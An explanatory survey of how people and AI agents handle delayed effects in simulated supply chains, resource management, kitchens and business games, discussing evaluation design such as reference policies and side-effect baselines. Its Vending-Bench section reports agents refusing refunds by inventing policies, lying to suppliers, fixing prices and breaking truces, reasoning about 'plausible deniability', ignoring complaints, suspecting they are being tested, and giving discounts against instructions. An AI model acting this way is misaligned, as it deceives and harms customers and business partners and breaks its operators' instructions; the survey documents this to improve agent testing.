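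An evaluator who looked only at stock would see no difference between the two players for the first four weeks, even though one of them made the mistake in week 1. A beer game test therefore has to record orders and the supply line as well as stock.

Sterman fitted the rule to 44 players in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989). On average α was 0.26 and β was 0.34, so players gave a case on order about a third of the weight of a case in stock. Their teams' costs averaged about $2,028. With well-chosen settings for the same rule, costs would have been about $204.

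### Information that arrives late

In Brehmer's fire-fighting experiments, players sent units to a spreading forest fire, and the units reported back. When Brehmer delayed the reports, players controlled the fires less well. They also did little to allow for the delay, though they could have left more decisions to the units on the spot.

Players in the beer game and the fire-fighting task have a lot to attend to at once, so it's hard to tell how much of their trouble comes from delay itself. *Delayed reward information is underweighted in reinforcement learning with dispersed feedback* (Cotet, Poensgen and Krajbich, 2026) uses a task that removes nearly all the other demands. Participants repeatedly chose between two colours or two patterns, each worth a certain number of points. They saw part of the points immediately and the rest after their next choice. Both parts counted equally towards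 the final payment, and the display showed which choice each part belonged to.

People still gave the immediate points more weight, by a factor of 2.4 in the first study and 1.4 in the second, or roughly twice as much overall. This cost them money. In the first study, they picked the better option 88% of the time when it also gave more immediate points, but only 53% of the time when the worse option did.

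The bias grew stronger with practice, whereas the people running the tank had improved. The bias wasn't universal, since a learning model that treated both kinds of feedback alike fit about half of the participants better. In a test of agents, then, a longer run doesn't necessarily teach a player to give late effects enough weight.

### Do agents ignore goods on order?

In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested agents for the error that β measures. They built supply chains from GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and two DeepSeek models and ran each line-up 32 times, with 20 rounds per run. Customers bought a random number of cases, from 0 to 8. In every line-up, orders became more variable further up the chain.

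Jiang and colleagues then estimated how much an agent reduced its next order for an extra case in stock and for an extra case on order. A player who counts both fully would make the same reduction for each. In every line-up, including the one made up entirely of GPT-5 agents, the agents reduced their orders less for a case on order. A simple reference policy that followed recent demand and subtracted incoming goods did not show this pattern.

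This is good evidence that agents also make the human error, but Jiang and colleagues report only its direction and statistical significance, with no estimate of its size to compare with Sterman's 0.34. The agents' instructions list demand, inventory, backlog and arriving deliveries as the information available to them. An agent without a running total of its open orders may neglect them because it has lost count, which is a different fault from seeing the total and ignoring it. Showing agents the total in half the runs would distinguish these two faults.

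The chains were steadier when every agent could see all the stock levels, and the average cost of the GPT-5 chain fell from 567 to 412. But the agents still gave too little weight to goods on order, so the underlying error remained despite the better score. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of information. The instructions in the runs with shared stock levels told agents to make "globally optimal decisions", so those runs changed the agents' goal as well as what they knew.

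The same caution applies to a result from the mixed chains. When Jiang and colleagues put one stronger model among weaker ones, at any position above the retailer, it lowered its own costs but raised the total for the chain. They call this self-interested behaviour, but the game's rules make each position responsible for its own costs, so the agent may have been pursuing the goal it was given.

*AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) covers five models from 2024 and 2025 on several inventory tasks. For the beer game, it divides the spread of orders at one level of the supply chain by the spread at the level below, so a ratio above 1 means the swings are growing. All five models showed the bullwhip effect, with ratios as high as 28.6. Sharing information brought one of Qwen-2.5's ratios down from 13.8 to 4.5. With GPT-4o it brought the ratio close to zero, but that was because the agents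 had started copying their partners' orders, so a low ratio alone does not prove good management.

*AIM-Bench* also shows that a one-off decision reveals little about how well a model manages a delayed system. In one task, the agent buys stock for a single selling period and loses whatever it doesn't sell. People tend to order too close to average demand, and so did four of the five models. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite showed no such bias, but it had the largest swings and the highest costs in the beer game, where each order also affects later weeks.

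For another inventory task, Zhao and colleagues computed the best order in hindsight and measured how far each agent's orders were from it. GPT-4.1 and Qwen-2.5 ran out of stock equally often, in about a quarter of periods, but GPT-4.1's orders were closer to the best ones (a distance of 467, compared with 608 for Qwen-2.5). Scoring the orders can therefore show a difference between agents that isn't visible in their stockout rates.

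Although agents make some of the same mistakes as people, they aren't a substitute for human players. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) repeated nine published management experiments with language models, including a beer game. The models often reproduced the direction of the human results but not the spread of individual responses. The human data that Jiang and colleagues use for comparison show how wide that spread can be. At one site, the variance of players' orders had a median of about 20 and a mean of 8,434, so a few players must have completely lost control of their orders. The agents' mean variance was between 29 and 58.

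### Thirty runs of the same game

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, compared the costs of AI agents with those of human teams. The human teams were made up of more than 100 students from 12 Georgia Tech classes, who had played under the same conditions. For the agent teams, they used the same language model in all four positions and played 30 games of 25 weeks with each set-up.

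The best set-up had costs up to 80% lower than those of the student teams. It used Qwen-3 4B, a small open-weight model, with a revised prompt, shared information and a spending limit. Without these additions, Qwen-3 4B's costs were already 77% lower than the students', so most of the advantage came from the model. Also without them, GPT-5 mini's costs were 33% lower than the students', while those of the older GPT-4o mini were about twice as high.

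Telling every position what customers had bought that week reduced costs for all the models. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of how much demand varied helped GPT-4o mini a great deal, but the more advanced models did worse with these additions than with that week's figure alone.

An 80% saving may still be far from the best possible result, because the students may have played badly. Sterman's teams spent about ten times as much as a well-tuned ordering rule. If the Georgia Tech teams did equally badly, an agent that cut their costs by 80% would still spend twice as much as the rule. Running the rule in the same game would be an easy way to check.

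The averages also hide how much results varied between games. Customer demand and instructions were identical each time, yet GPT-5 mini's worst game cost more than twice its average:

| Model | Average cost | Worst of 30 games | Standard deviation as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
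| Qwen-3 4B after further training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

To find the source of this variation, Long and colleagues compared each position's orders in the same week across all 30 games. The retailer's orders barely differed, but the differences were larger further up the chain, towards the distributor and the factory, and grew over the weeks. They call this the "agent bullwhip". Unlike the ordinary bullwhip effect, which refers to swings within one game, it refers to differences between games that should have gone the same way.

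The pattern appeared even when customers bought exactly 4 cases every week, so changing demand can't have caused it. If the wholesaler happens to order a few more cases in one game than in another, the distributor's stock and next order also differ between the games. The delays make these differences last for weeks.

A common remedy for erratic language models is to ask for the same decision many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and with 100 answers per order, and the results still varied. They attributed this to a poor ordering policy that overreacts to shortages and neglects goods on the way. But a player who followed such a policy exactly would get the same bad result every time, so some randomness must start the differences. Voting probably leaves a little randomness, which the supply chain then amplifies.

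The spending limit worked better. It stopped agents from placing huge orders when they ran short, and cut average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. Long and colleagues report a saving for Qwen-3 4B of 3% in one place and 22% in another. Where they report 22%, they also report that the cost of its worst game fell by 45% and the standard deviation fell from 26% to 12% of the average. But they set the limit at twice the customers' total demand over the game, which a real manager wouldn't know in advance. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the information about demand contained in the limit.

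Further training produced the biggest improvement. The model played groups of games with random demand, and training made a decision more likely if it led to lower costs than the same position's decisions in the same week of the other games. The most successful version scored each decision by the position's total costs from that week to the end of the game, so the score for an excessive order included the costs it caused when the beer arrived weeks later. Qwen-3 4B's average cost fell by 40% on the standard demand pattern, which it hadn't trained on.

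Training a separate model for each position on only that position's costs gave worse results than no training. Long and colleagues conclude that training requires information about costs across the whole chain. However, their most successful shared model also learned from each position's own costs, so the more important difference was probably that it learned from all four positions at once.

### When the world doesn't wait

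In all of these agent studies, the simulation pauses until the model responds. An agent can take ten seconds or ten minutes to place an order, and no beer moves in the meantime. People in Brehmer's experiments, by contrast, had to decide what to do while the simulated fires kept burning.

In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much this pause helps agents. They built 180 tasks from six kinds of video game, including Snake, Tetris and a Mario platform game, and ran each task both with the game paused during each response and with it running. In the running version, the agent's last action stays in force until the next one arrives. In one game of Snake, turning left was safe when the model saw the board, but the model took 824 milliseconds to answer and the snake moved every 667 milliseconds. The snake had moved by the time it turned, and the turn killed it.

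GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds per response, while Jev, a model that picks from a list of possible actions, took about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six games when they were paused, but when they were running, it averaged 1.51 out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51.

Speed alone wasn't enough, since no model averaged more than 16.62 in the running games. Pan and colleagues improved Jev's results by having GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures between games, test corrections with the game paused, and write instructions for Jev to follow. With these instructions, Jev's average rose to 24.19 without help from the slower model during play.

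The delay comes from the supply chain in the beer game and from the agent in these video games. In both, the agent must act on the state the system will be in when its action takes effect. If the game keeps running while the agent decides, the score also depends on how fast the model's provider returns an answer. Whether a test should pause the game depends on the job. Pausing is fair for a weekly beer order, where nineteen seconds makes no difference, but for an agent that directs fire crews it would leave out part of what makes the job difficult.

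## Side effects that appear late

A late side effect is a delayed consequence that the player didn't want, such as the drop in output after a Tailorshop player skips maintenance. A case of beer that arrives three weeks after the order is also delayed, but the player wanted it. Both consequences eventually affect the score, but others never do. If a simulated shopkeeper refuses to refund a customer for a faulty drink, and the score is the cash in the bank, the score never includes the customer's loss.

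Whether a harm affects the score depends on the rules of the simulation. If customers who are refused refunds stop buying, the refusal affects the score later, much as a company loses customers because of earlier shortfalls in the business simulation SMB Bench. If they stop buying only after the last step, the harm doesn't affect the score.

### A ten-step example

Suppose a test lasts ten steps, and on each step the agent can act or wait. An action adds 3 to the score immediately and subtracts 1 on every step from three steps later until the end. An agent that acts on every step scores 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2, −3 and −4, a total of 2.

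Each action earns 3, but earlier actions cause more damage before the test ends. An action on step 1 causes 7 in damage, so it loses 4 overall. An action on step 5 breaks even. An action on step 8, 9 or 10 keeps the full 3 because its damage would begin after the test is over. The best plan is to act only on steps 6 to 10, for a total of 12.

Actions taken late in the test look good only because most of their damage happens after it ends. If the builder always counts seven steps of damage for an action, each one nets 3 − 7 = −4, and the best plan is never to act.

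| Plan | Score when the test stops at step 10 | Score with seven steps of damage always charged |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 0 |
| Act on every step | 2 | −40 |
| Act on steps 6 to 10 only | 12 | −20 |
| Act on steps 1 to 5, then stop | −10 | −20 |

The middle column is a poor measure of what an agent understands. An agent that knows about the damage but ignores any that occurs after the end scores 12, one that never notices the damage scores 2, and one that knows about it and refuses to cause it scores 0. An agent that discovers the damage halfway through and stops scores lowest, because the damage from its early actions lowers its score and it forgoes the later actions that would have raised it.

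A builder can include later damage in the agent's score by running the simulation past the agent's last decision. Nine more steps would be enough here. In a shop or factory, though, nine steps without management would cause damage themselves, so it's better to have a reference policy take over. The reference policy's results then reflect the difference between the state the agent left and a well-kept one. Hiding the end date is simpler and stops the agent from timing its actions around it, but the score still omits damage that appears after that date.

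### People managing a resource alone

The best-known human case is Tanaland, an imaginary region of East Africa that Dörner and Franz Reither simulated in the 1970s. Dörner retold the study in *The Logic of Failure*. Twelve people each got dictatorial power over the region for ten simulated years and had to improve life for its farmers and cattle herders. They could ask questions and give orders on six occasions.

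Most players began well by improving medical care and the food supply, and the population grew. But food production grew roughly linearly while the population grew exponentially, and famine followed. Pest control could also go wrong. When players killed the small animals that ate the crops, insects multiplied because fewer animals were eating them, and leopards that had lost their prey attacked the cattle.

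The study was descriptive, with twelve players, one world, no comparison group and no calculation of the best possible result. It shows that intelligent people can cause such disasters while trying to help, but not how much of the trouble came from delay, the number of variables or the players' lack of farming knowledge.

*Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource*, by the Norwegian researcher Erling Moxnes, describes an experiment in which 48 people set yearly reindeer quotas for 12 simulated years. The quotas were for a district in northern Norway where earlier herds had eaten most of the lichen. The usual explanation for overgrazing is the tragedy of the commons, in which each of several users gains by taking more before the others do. To rule this out, Moxnes had each player set the quota for the whole district, with no rivals.

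Lichen is hard to manage because its growth depends on how much of it is left. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pasture can hold 100 units of lichen and that a stock of L grows by 0.2 × L × (1 − L/100) a year. At 50 units it grows by 5, so a herd that eats 4 a year is harmless. At 20 units it grows by only 3.2, so the same herd reduces the stock by 0.8 in the first year and eats the last of it by the twelfth. If the manager instead keeps all reindeer off for seven years, the lichen recovers to about 49 units and can then feed a herd that eats about 5 a year indefinitely.

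Over 12 years the destructive plan still looks better, with about 46 units eaten compared with 25 under the patient plan. The patient plan overtakes it only in year 17. A test that counted 12 years of income would therefore reward ruining the pasture. Moxnes avoided this by telling players to maximise income over an infinite horizon and scoring them the same way.

All 48 players still allowed too many reindeer. On average they earned 342 million Norwegian kroner, 29% of the 1,184 million that the best policy would have earned, and half earned less than 10% of that amount. The best player came within 7% of it, so the task was possible.

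Moxnes also varied what players knew. Half of them got exact figures for how fast lichen regrows at each level. They averaged 509 million kroner, compared with 175 million for the rest, but this was still only 43% of the optimum. Describing how the lichen system works without giving the figures had no significant effect.

Moxnes suspected that most players had a static picture of the problem, in which fewer reindeer means more lichen. In the invented pasture, a manager with 20 units of lichen who cuts the herd's consumption from 4 to 3.5 will still see the stock fall to 19.7. A manager with a static picture would see this as evidence that the cut failed, although the stock would have fallen to 19.2 without it. Moxnes thought this could explain why some players cut quotas slowly and others moved them in the wrong direction.

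A second Moxnes experiment, *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons* (1998), had 83 participants, most of them from the Norwegian fishing industry. Each was the sole owner of a simulated fish stock that nobody had fished before. They built fleets that were on average 60% too large and reduced the stock to 15% below its best level. This was a much milder failure than the ruined pastures, perhaps because these players started with a healthy stock, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

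Later work supports this. *Social Dilemmas are Only Part of the Story* reports that most people who harvested a resource alone did not come close to the best strategy, and their results were related to how well they understood the instructions. Letting people try the dynamics seems to help more than describing them. *Simulation-enhanced descriptions of dynamic problems* repeated a later version of the reindeer task and added a small interactive program that showed how lichen growth changes. Players then misjudged the system less, starting with their first attempt. An agent that can write code could build such a program for itself, so a test should record whether it does.

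In *Challenges for sustainability* (2023), expert advice to act early counteracted people's habit of waiting to see what happens, but most of the benefit disappeared when players also heard misleading advice to wait.

### Measured against what?

The manager who cut the herd and saw the lichen fall compared the pasture with its own past. To isolate the effect of the cut, the manager would need to compare it with the same pasture in the same year without the cut, which is impossible in real life. In a microworld, the evaluator can copy the state, run one copy with the action and one without it, and calculate the difference between the results. Both copies need the same random events, or the effect of different weather may be mistaken for an effect of the action.

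Around 2018, AI safety researchers were looking for ways to train agents to avoid side effects without listing every object an agent should leave alone. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, penalised an agent for making other states of the world harder to reach. Alexander Turner and colleagues, in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, penalised it for changing how well it could pursue other goals. Both penalties need a baseline, which is a version of events to compare with what the agent did.

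An inaction baseline is the world in which the agent has done nothing since the start. A stepwise baseline keeps everything the agent has already done and removes only its latest action. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a vase on a conveyor belt, where the agent earns a reward for lifting the vase off before it falls and breaks. Under an inaction baseline the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a side effect, and the agent can avoid the penalty by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. Under a stepwise baseline the agent has no reason to put the vase back, because once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe.

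But a stepwise baseline misses delayed harm if the evaluator compares only the present moment. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is intact in both versions when it leaves the agent's hand. When it hits the ground, it breaks in both, because by then the fall is part of the shared past. The same thing happens in the ten-step example when the agent acts on every step:

| Step | Actual income | Income if the agent had never acted | Income if it skips only this step | Effect by the stepwise comparison |
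|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | +3 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | −1 | +3 |
| 7 | −1 | 0 | −4 | +3 |
| 10 | −4 | 0 | −7 | +3 |

Every action appears to earn 3 and cause no harm. The inaction baseline shows the harm but not which action caused it. The −4 on step 10 combines the 3 earned on that step with the damage from seven earlier actions.

To detect the delayed harm, the evaluator can run the simulation forward both with and without the action. The version with the action earns 3 more than the other on step 1, the same on steps 2 and 3, and 1 less on each of steps 4 through 10, for a total difference of −4. The evaluator has to run both versions far enough ahead, since an evaluator who stopped after step 3 would still find no harm.

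The choice of baseline matters less for an evaluator who only wants to measure side effects than it does in training. If each stepwise comparison runs to the end of the test and the agent does nothing further in either version, the differences add up exactly to the gap between the actual outcome and the outcome if the agent had never acted. In the example, they run from −4 for the first action to +3 for the last three, and they add up to 2. The stepwise comparison divides this total among the actions. The vase problem arises because a penalty treats any change as bad, even an improvement.

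"Doing nothing" also needs a definition. In the Tailorshop it could mean repeating last month's settings or spending nothing. If it means spending nothing, damage from skipped maintenance doesn't count as a side effect. A policy that carries out the ordinary duties is a fairer baseline for a manager whose job includes upkeep.

### Household plans that fail after the last step

Language models also overlook harm that appears late in ordinary household tasks. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested six models on writing complete plans for 100 cooking tasks in a simulated kitchen with 77 kinds of action and 262 objects. The plans averaged about 27 actions. The program that runs them detects both immediate failures, such as chopping without a knife, and latent failures, which spoil the result without stopping the plan.

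In the typical latent failure, the agent slices raw chicken on a cutting board, cooks the chicken, and then chops salad on the same unwashed board. Every action succeeds. The program marks the board as contaminated when the chicken touches it, passes the mark on to the vegetables, and checks at the end whether the agent has served contaminated food that it never cooked. Nobody has fallen ill by then, so this check is another way to penalize the agent for harm that would occur after the test ends.

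No model produced more than 17 failure-free plans out of 100. Latent failures appeared in 29% of Claude Opus 4.6's plans and 56% of GPT-5.4's, with the other four models in between. Some of these failures were reversible, such as a stove left on, but 20% to 45% of plans had at least one that was irreversible.

Lu and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4 different kinds of help:

| Method | Immediate failures per plan | Latent failures per plan |
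|---|---|---|
| Write the whole plan at once | 1.75 | 1.11 |
| See the state of the kitchen after each action | 0.06 | 1.98 |
| Keep track of states while planning | 0.69 | 1.13 |
| Check each action for hazards while planning | 1.57 | 0.55 |
| Track states and check for hazards | 0.47 | 0.34 |

Giving agents feedback after each action nearly eliminated immediate failures but made latent ones more common. The feedback includes no warning about the salad, and the extra actions an agent takes to fix its visible mistakes create more chances to contaminate something. Adding feedback to make a test more realistic may therefore lead agents to finish more tasks but also do more hidden damage.

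The two kinds of planning help had almost separate effects. Tracking states did not reduce latent failures, while checking for hazards halved them. The checks involved no feedback from the kitchen, so GPT-5.4 probably already had the information that raw chicken contaminates a cutting board. It lacked a prompt to use that information while planning a meal. However, asking the model to check for hazards also indicates that hazards matter, so the improvement could come from better foresight or from clearer information about what the user wants.

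### Refunds, lies and broken agreements

In Vending-Bench, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco to run for a year. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and deals with complaints. Customers can write at any time to demand refunds. Andon Labs tells the agent that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end, according to the company's *Vending-Bench 2*. In the competitive version, the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another.

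Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School used this simulation to study misconduct in 20 commercial models, some running alone and some in groups of four. The agents were not told to break or follow legal or ethical rules. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*, agents refused refunds by calling defects normal variation, invented company policies to avoid returns, and fixed prices with competitors. Three agents formed a cartel called the Bay Street Triumvirate, which broke up when one member caught another undercutting the agreed prices.

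Andon Labs ran Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model from the summer of 2026, in the Arena against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that over six games Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. Opus 5 also made up competing bids when it negotiated with suppliers, and it broke 11 truces with rivals, compared with two by GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Kimi K3. Agents could write to a management address, but the only reply was an automatic message that management might or might not act on the report.

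Breaking an agreement can have later consequences that the score captures. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes one such case. All the agents were buying drinks for $1.50, and GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to sell them for no less than $2.15. It then cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 matched the price, which removed the advantage, and GPT-5.6 Sol complained to management and asked for a penalty against Opus 5. The agent that broke the agreement faced a late side effect of its own action because its competitor could retaliate, which a customer who doesn't get a refund cannot do in the same way.

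A count of lies is meaningful only if it excludes mistakes. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it deliberately invented the figure. By this standard, Claude Opus 5.5 lied when it sent a new supplier a list of prices its previous distributor had supposedly charged. Every price on the list was between 78% and 80% of what Opus had actually paid.

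One kind of misconduct does not predict the others. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, so it would have passed a test that checked only for cartels. But it kept lying to suppliers and refusing refunds.

Misconduct doesn't reliably raise an agent's final balance. Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Astra had the highest balance of any model and never lied, while GPT-6 Sol, which did lie, came second. However, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. The final balance doesn't show how the agent earned it, so the agent's conduct has to be recorded separately.

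### Failure to foresee, or indifference

An agent may refuse a refund because it hasn't considered the customer's interests, or because it has considered them and gives them no weight. Tests in which agents run vending machines have produced good examples of both.

In 2025, Andon Labs ran real vending machines in the offices of technology companies. Its *Safety Report* (2025) describes a Claude Sonnet 4 agent that sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and called it an incredible investment. The business received the cash at once but would have to supply the goods later, a cost the agent plainly failed to foresee. Agents from that period were also so eager to please that they gave discounts against instructions.

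The 2026 models often described the misconduct before committing it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports a run in which Claude Fable 5 called price fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and later considered proposing it as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 reasoned it could ignore refund emails because there was no clear penalty. Soltes calls the misconduct in the Harvard study deliberate, and the word fits cases like these.

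The idea that agents foresee harm and accept it fits another of the study's findings less well. The simulation charged agents for the text they produced, so thinking cost money. In the reasoning logs, agents at first weighed refund requests carefully, but later they dismissed most of them, often without review. By then they had stopped looking, so they weren't foreseeing harm to a particular customer. That was still a choice, but it was more like a manager deciding not to read complaints than reading them and lying.

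The instructions explain some of this conduct. They name a single measure of success, and in tests of Claude Mythos Preview the Arena version also threatened underperforming agents with shutdown, according to *Andon Labs*, a web page that summarises an Anthropic report on the model. But they don't explain all of the conduct, because other models given similar instructions didn't lie or withhold refunds.

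A harder objection is that nobody is harmed in a simulation. Fable 5 considered skipping a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway", which was true. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a later version, Fable 5.2, recalled the research paper behind the test and suspected that suppliers' failures and customers' complaints were traps. Indifference to a simulated customer doesn't prove indifference to a real one, but it isn't reassuring, since an agent could mistake a real customer for a simulated one.

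A builder can at least separate poor foresight from indifference by changing what happens after the agent refuses a refund. In one version of the world, customers who are refused refunds tell others, and sales fall a month later. The second version is the same, except that the agent is told about this effect in its instructions. In the third, sales never fall, and the agent is told this too. An agent that pays refunds only in the second version can act to protect its balance but didn't foresee the loss without help. An agent that pays in the first two and refuses in the third foresaw the loss of sales and had no other reason to pay. An agent that pays in all three treats the refund as something it owes the customer.

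## Recognising a problem and acting on it

An agent that foresees lost sales may still do nothing to prevent them. Several recent tests of agents have found this knowing-doing gap. Psychologists first became interested in the opposite case, in which people control a system well but can't explain how they do it.

### The sugar factory

The best-known evidence comes from a simulated sugar factory that follows one equation:

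output = 2 × workers − previous output

Workers are counted in hundreds and output in thousands of tons, and both range from 1 to 12. On about two thirds of turns, the program also moves the output up or down by one unit at random. The player tries to produce 9,000 tons, and anything from 8,000 to 10,000 counts as a hit.

The factory starts at 6,000 tons. Ignoring the random part, a player who guesses that 9,000 tons takes 900 workers will produce 12,000 (2 × 9 − 6 = 12). If the player keeps 900 workers, output alternates between 6,000 and 12,000 tons and never hits the target. The right number of workers, in hundreds, is halfway between the previous output and the target, in thousands of tons. From 6,000 tons that means 750 workers, and since the player hires in hundreds, either 700 or 800 will do. Once output is at 9,000, 900 workers keep it there.

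*On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (Berry and Broadbent, 1984) reports three experiments with small systems of this kind. Practice made people better at controlling a system but no better at answering written questions about it. Explaining the system to them improved their answers but not their control. People who got the explanation and also talked aloud while they played controlled the system better, but talking aloud without the explanation made no difference.

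People who controlled the system better tended to give worse answers. Some psychologists took this as evidence of implicit learning, in which people learn without being aware of what they have learned. On this view, a separate mental process handles such learning and can interfere with learning explicit rules.

### Why good players gave poor answers

Berry herself co-wrote the main challenge to this reading. In *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995) pointed out that the questions described a situation, such as an output of 6,000 tons followed by a workforce of 900, and asked for the next output. Good players keep output near 9,000 tons, so they see far fewer different situations than bad players, who may answer more questions correctly for that reason alone.

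They tested this idea on 38 students in Bonn. In the second block of 30 turns, students who had seen more situations hit the target less often (a correlation of −0.40) and answered more questions correctly (0.37). The correlation between hitting the target and answering correctly was only −0.10, too weak to distinguish from zero. A statistical procedure separated out ten students, most of whom did well on both measures or badly on both. Among the other 28, the correlation was −0.73, but the procedure had sorted students by those same two measures, so it partly produced this result.

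A second experiment went against the explanation. Students whose target changed from block to block saw more situations than students with a constant target but answered fewer questions correctly (8.2 out of 24, compared with 9.7). Buchner and colleagues thought these students had seen too many situations to remember them.

The same paper shows that a player can hit the target fairly often without learning anything. Simulated players who always hired 900 workers averaged 10.3 hits in 30 turns, because the random changes sometimes moved output into the target range and kept it there for a while. The Bonn students averaged 7.6 hits in the first block and 9.1 in the second. Students in the 1984 experiment did somewhat better, but even a psychology experiment needs a reference policy, because without one it's easy to credit players with hidden knowledge that isn't needed to reach their scores.

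Shanks and St. John (1994) set two conditions for concluding that people are unaware of what they have learned. The questions must ask about the knowledge people used, and they must be sensitive enough to bring out everything relevant that people know. A player who has memorised "at 6,000 tons, hire 700" may fail a question about the general rule but could have reported that move if asked. As one remedy, they suggest having each player instruct a partner. If the partner then does equally well, the player could put the knowledge into words.

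They also cite Sanderson, who used a more complicated transport task. People's descriptions of the system changed a great deal with practice, well before they became much more accurate. A questionnaire that counts only correct answers would miss most of this learning.

Dienes and Berry (1997) still held a narrower claim, that people can learn to control a system without being able to describe freely to others how to make the decisions. This claim is compatible with most of the criticism, since asking people for a free description gives them few cues to what they know.

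In the other half of the 1984 result, an explanation improved answers but not control, which is closer to what happens with agents. Süß and Kretzschmar mention several later studies that also found no benefit from explaining a system to the people controlling it. They distinguish system knowledge (how the variables are connected) from action knowledge (what to do to reach a particular goal). In the sugar factory, the equation is system knowledge and "hire halfway between the last output and the target" is action knowledge. Deriving the rule from the equation takes a line of algebra, which a player may not think to do in the middle of a game.

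The two kinds of knowledge also transfer differently. In an experiment that Süß and Kretzschmar describe, one group explored a system with a specific goal and another without one. Both groups did equally well on that goal, but the group that had explored freely did better on a new one. Changing the goal partway through a run would therefore be a simple way to test whether an agent understands a system or has only learned which moves work.

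### Correct diagnoses and costly orders

Agents often state a correct diagnosis and then fail to act on it. *STOCKTAKE* cites an experiment by Schmied and colleagues with bandit tasks, in which a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. Models gave a correct rationale for 87% of decisions but still tended to choose the option that had looked best so far over the one their reasoning favoured.

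*STOCKTAKE* simulates 26 weeks of orders for an import company to measure what a correct diagnosis is worth. This is harder to determine in a business simulation than in a bandit task, where the experimenter can calculate the right choice. Customers want about 20 units a week. Sea freight costs about $4 a unit and takes three weeks, while air freight costs $15 and takes one. Each unit the company can't supply costs $20. Each unit in stock or in transit also costs $1 a week.

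The six hidden processes are customer demand, the supplier's reliability, freight prices, congestion at the port, product quality and the state of the Suez Canal. Some of their signs are deliberately misleading. The supplier's scorecard always looks one level better than the truth, and a false alarm at the canal looks exactly like the first week of a real closure. The agent must write a rationale with every order, and a second language model lists the problems the agent has named in it.

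Two reference policies face the same fixed sequence of shocks as the agent. One, the simple ordering rule, ignores all the warning signs. Every week it orders enough to bring stock plus goods on order back up to about 93 units, which is four weeks of demand plus a safety margin.

The Bayesian policy uses the same dashboard as the agent. Each week, it updates a probability for every possible state of each hidden process. It then simulates about 200 possible futures, tries a short list of orders and precautions in each, and chooses whichever is cheapest on average.

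The skill score places the agent between these two policies:

skill = (rule's cost − agent's cost) / (rule's cost − Bayesian policy's cost)

An agent's skill is 0 if it spends as much as the rule and 1 if it spends as much as the Bayesian policy. In one game, the rule cost $9,101, the Bayesian policy $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. The agent saved $562 of a possible $2,169, so its skill was 0.26. If it had spent $10,000, its skill would have been −0.41.

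The score is unstable when the two reference policies have nearly the same cost, because the formula then divides by a small number. In one of the 50 games, the rule had a lower cost than the Bayesian policy, and the skill averages exclude that game.

Each of four models played all 50 games once. They noticed nearly the same share of hidden failures but had very different costs:

| Model | Hidden failures detected | Average skill | Games cheaper than the rule | Correctly diagnosed bad weeks that ended out of stock |
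|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 | 34% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 | 26% |

The two models with negative scores named problems slightly sooner than the others. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average is a little misleading. The model beat the rule in more than half its games and had a median skill of 0.15, but a minority of games with very low scores pulled the average down.

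The last column of the table doesn't rank the models by their knowing-doing gap, although it looks like a direct measure of it. Grok 4.5 ran out of stock least often and still did worse than the rule, possibly because it paid too much for protection. All four models also ran out more often in bad weeks they had diagnosed than in bad weeks they had missed, probably because the worst weeks are the easiest to notice. Running out can also result from an order the agent placed weeks earlier.

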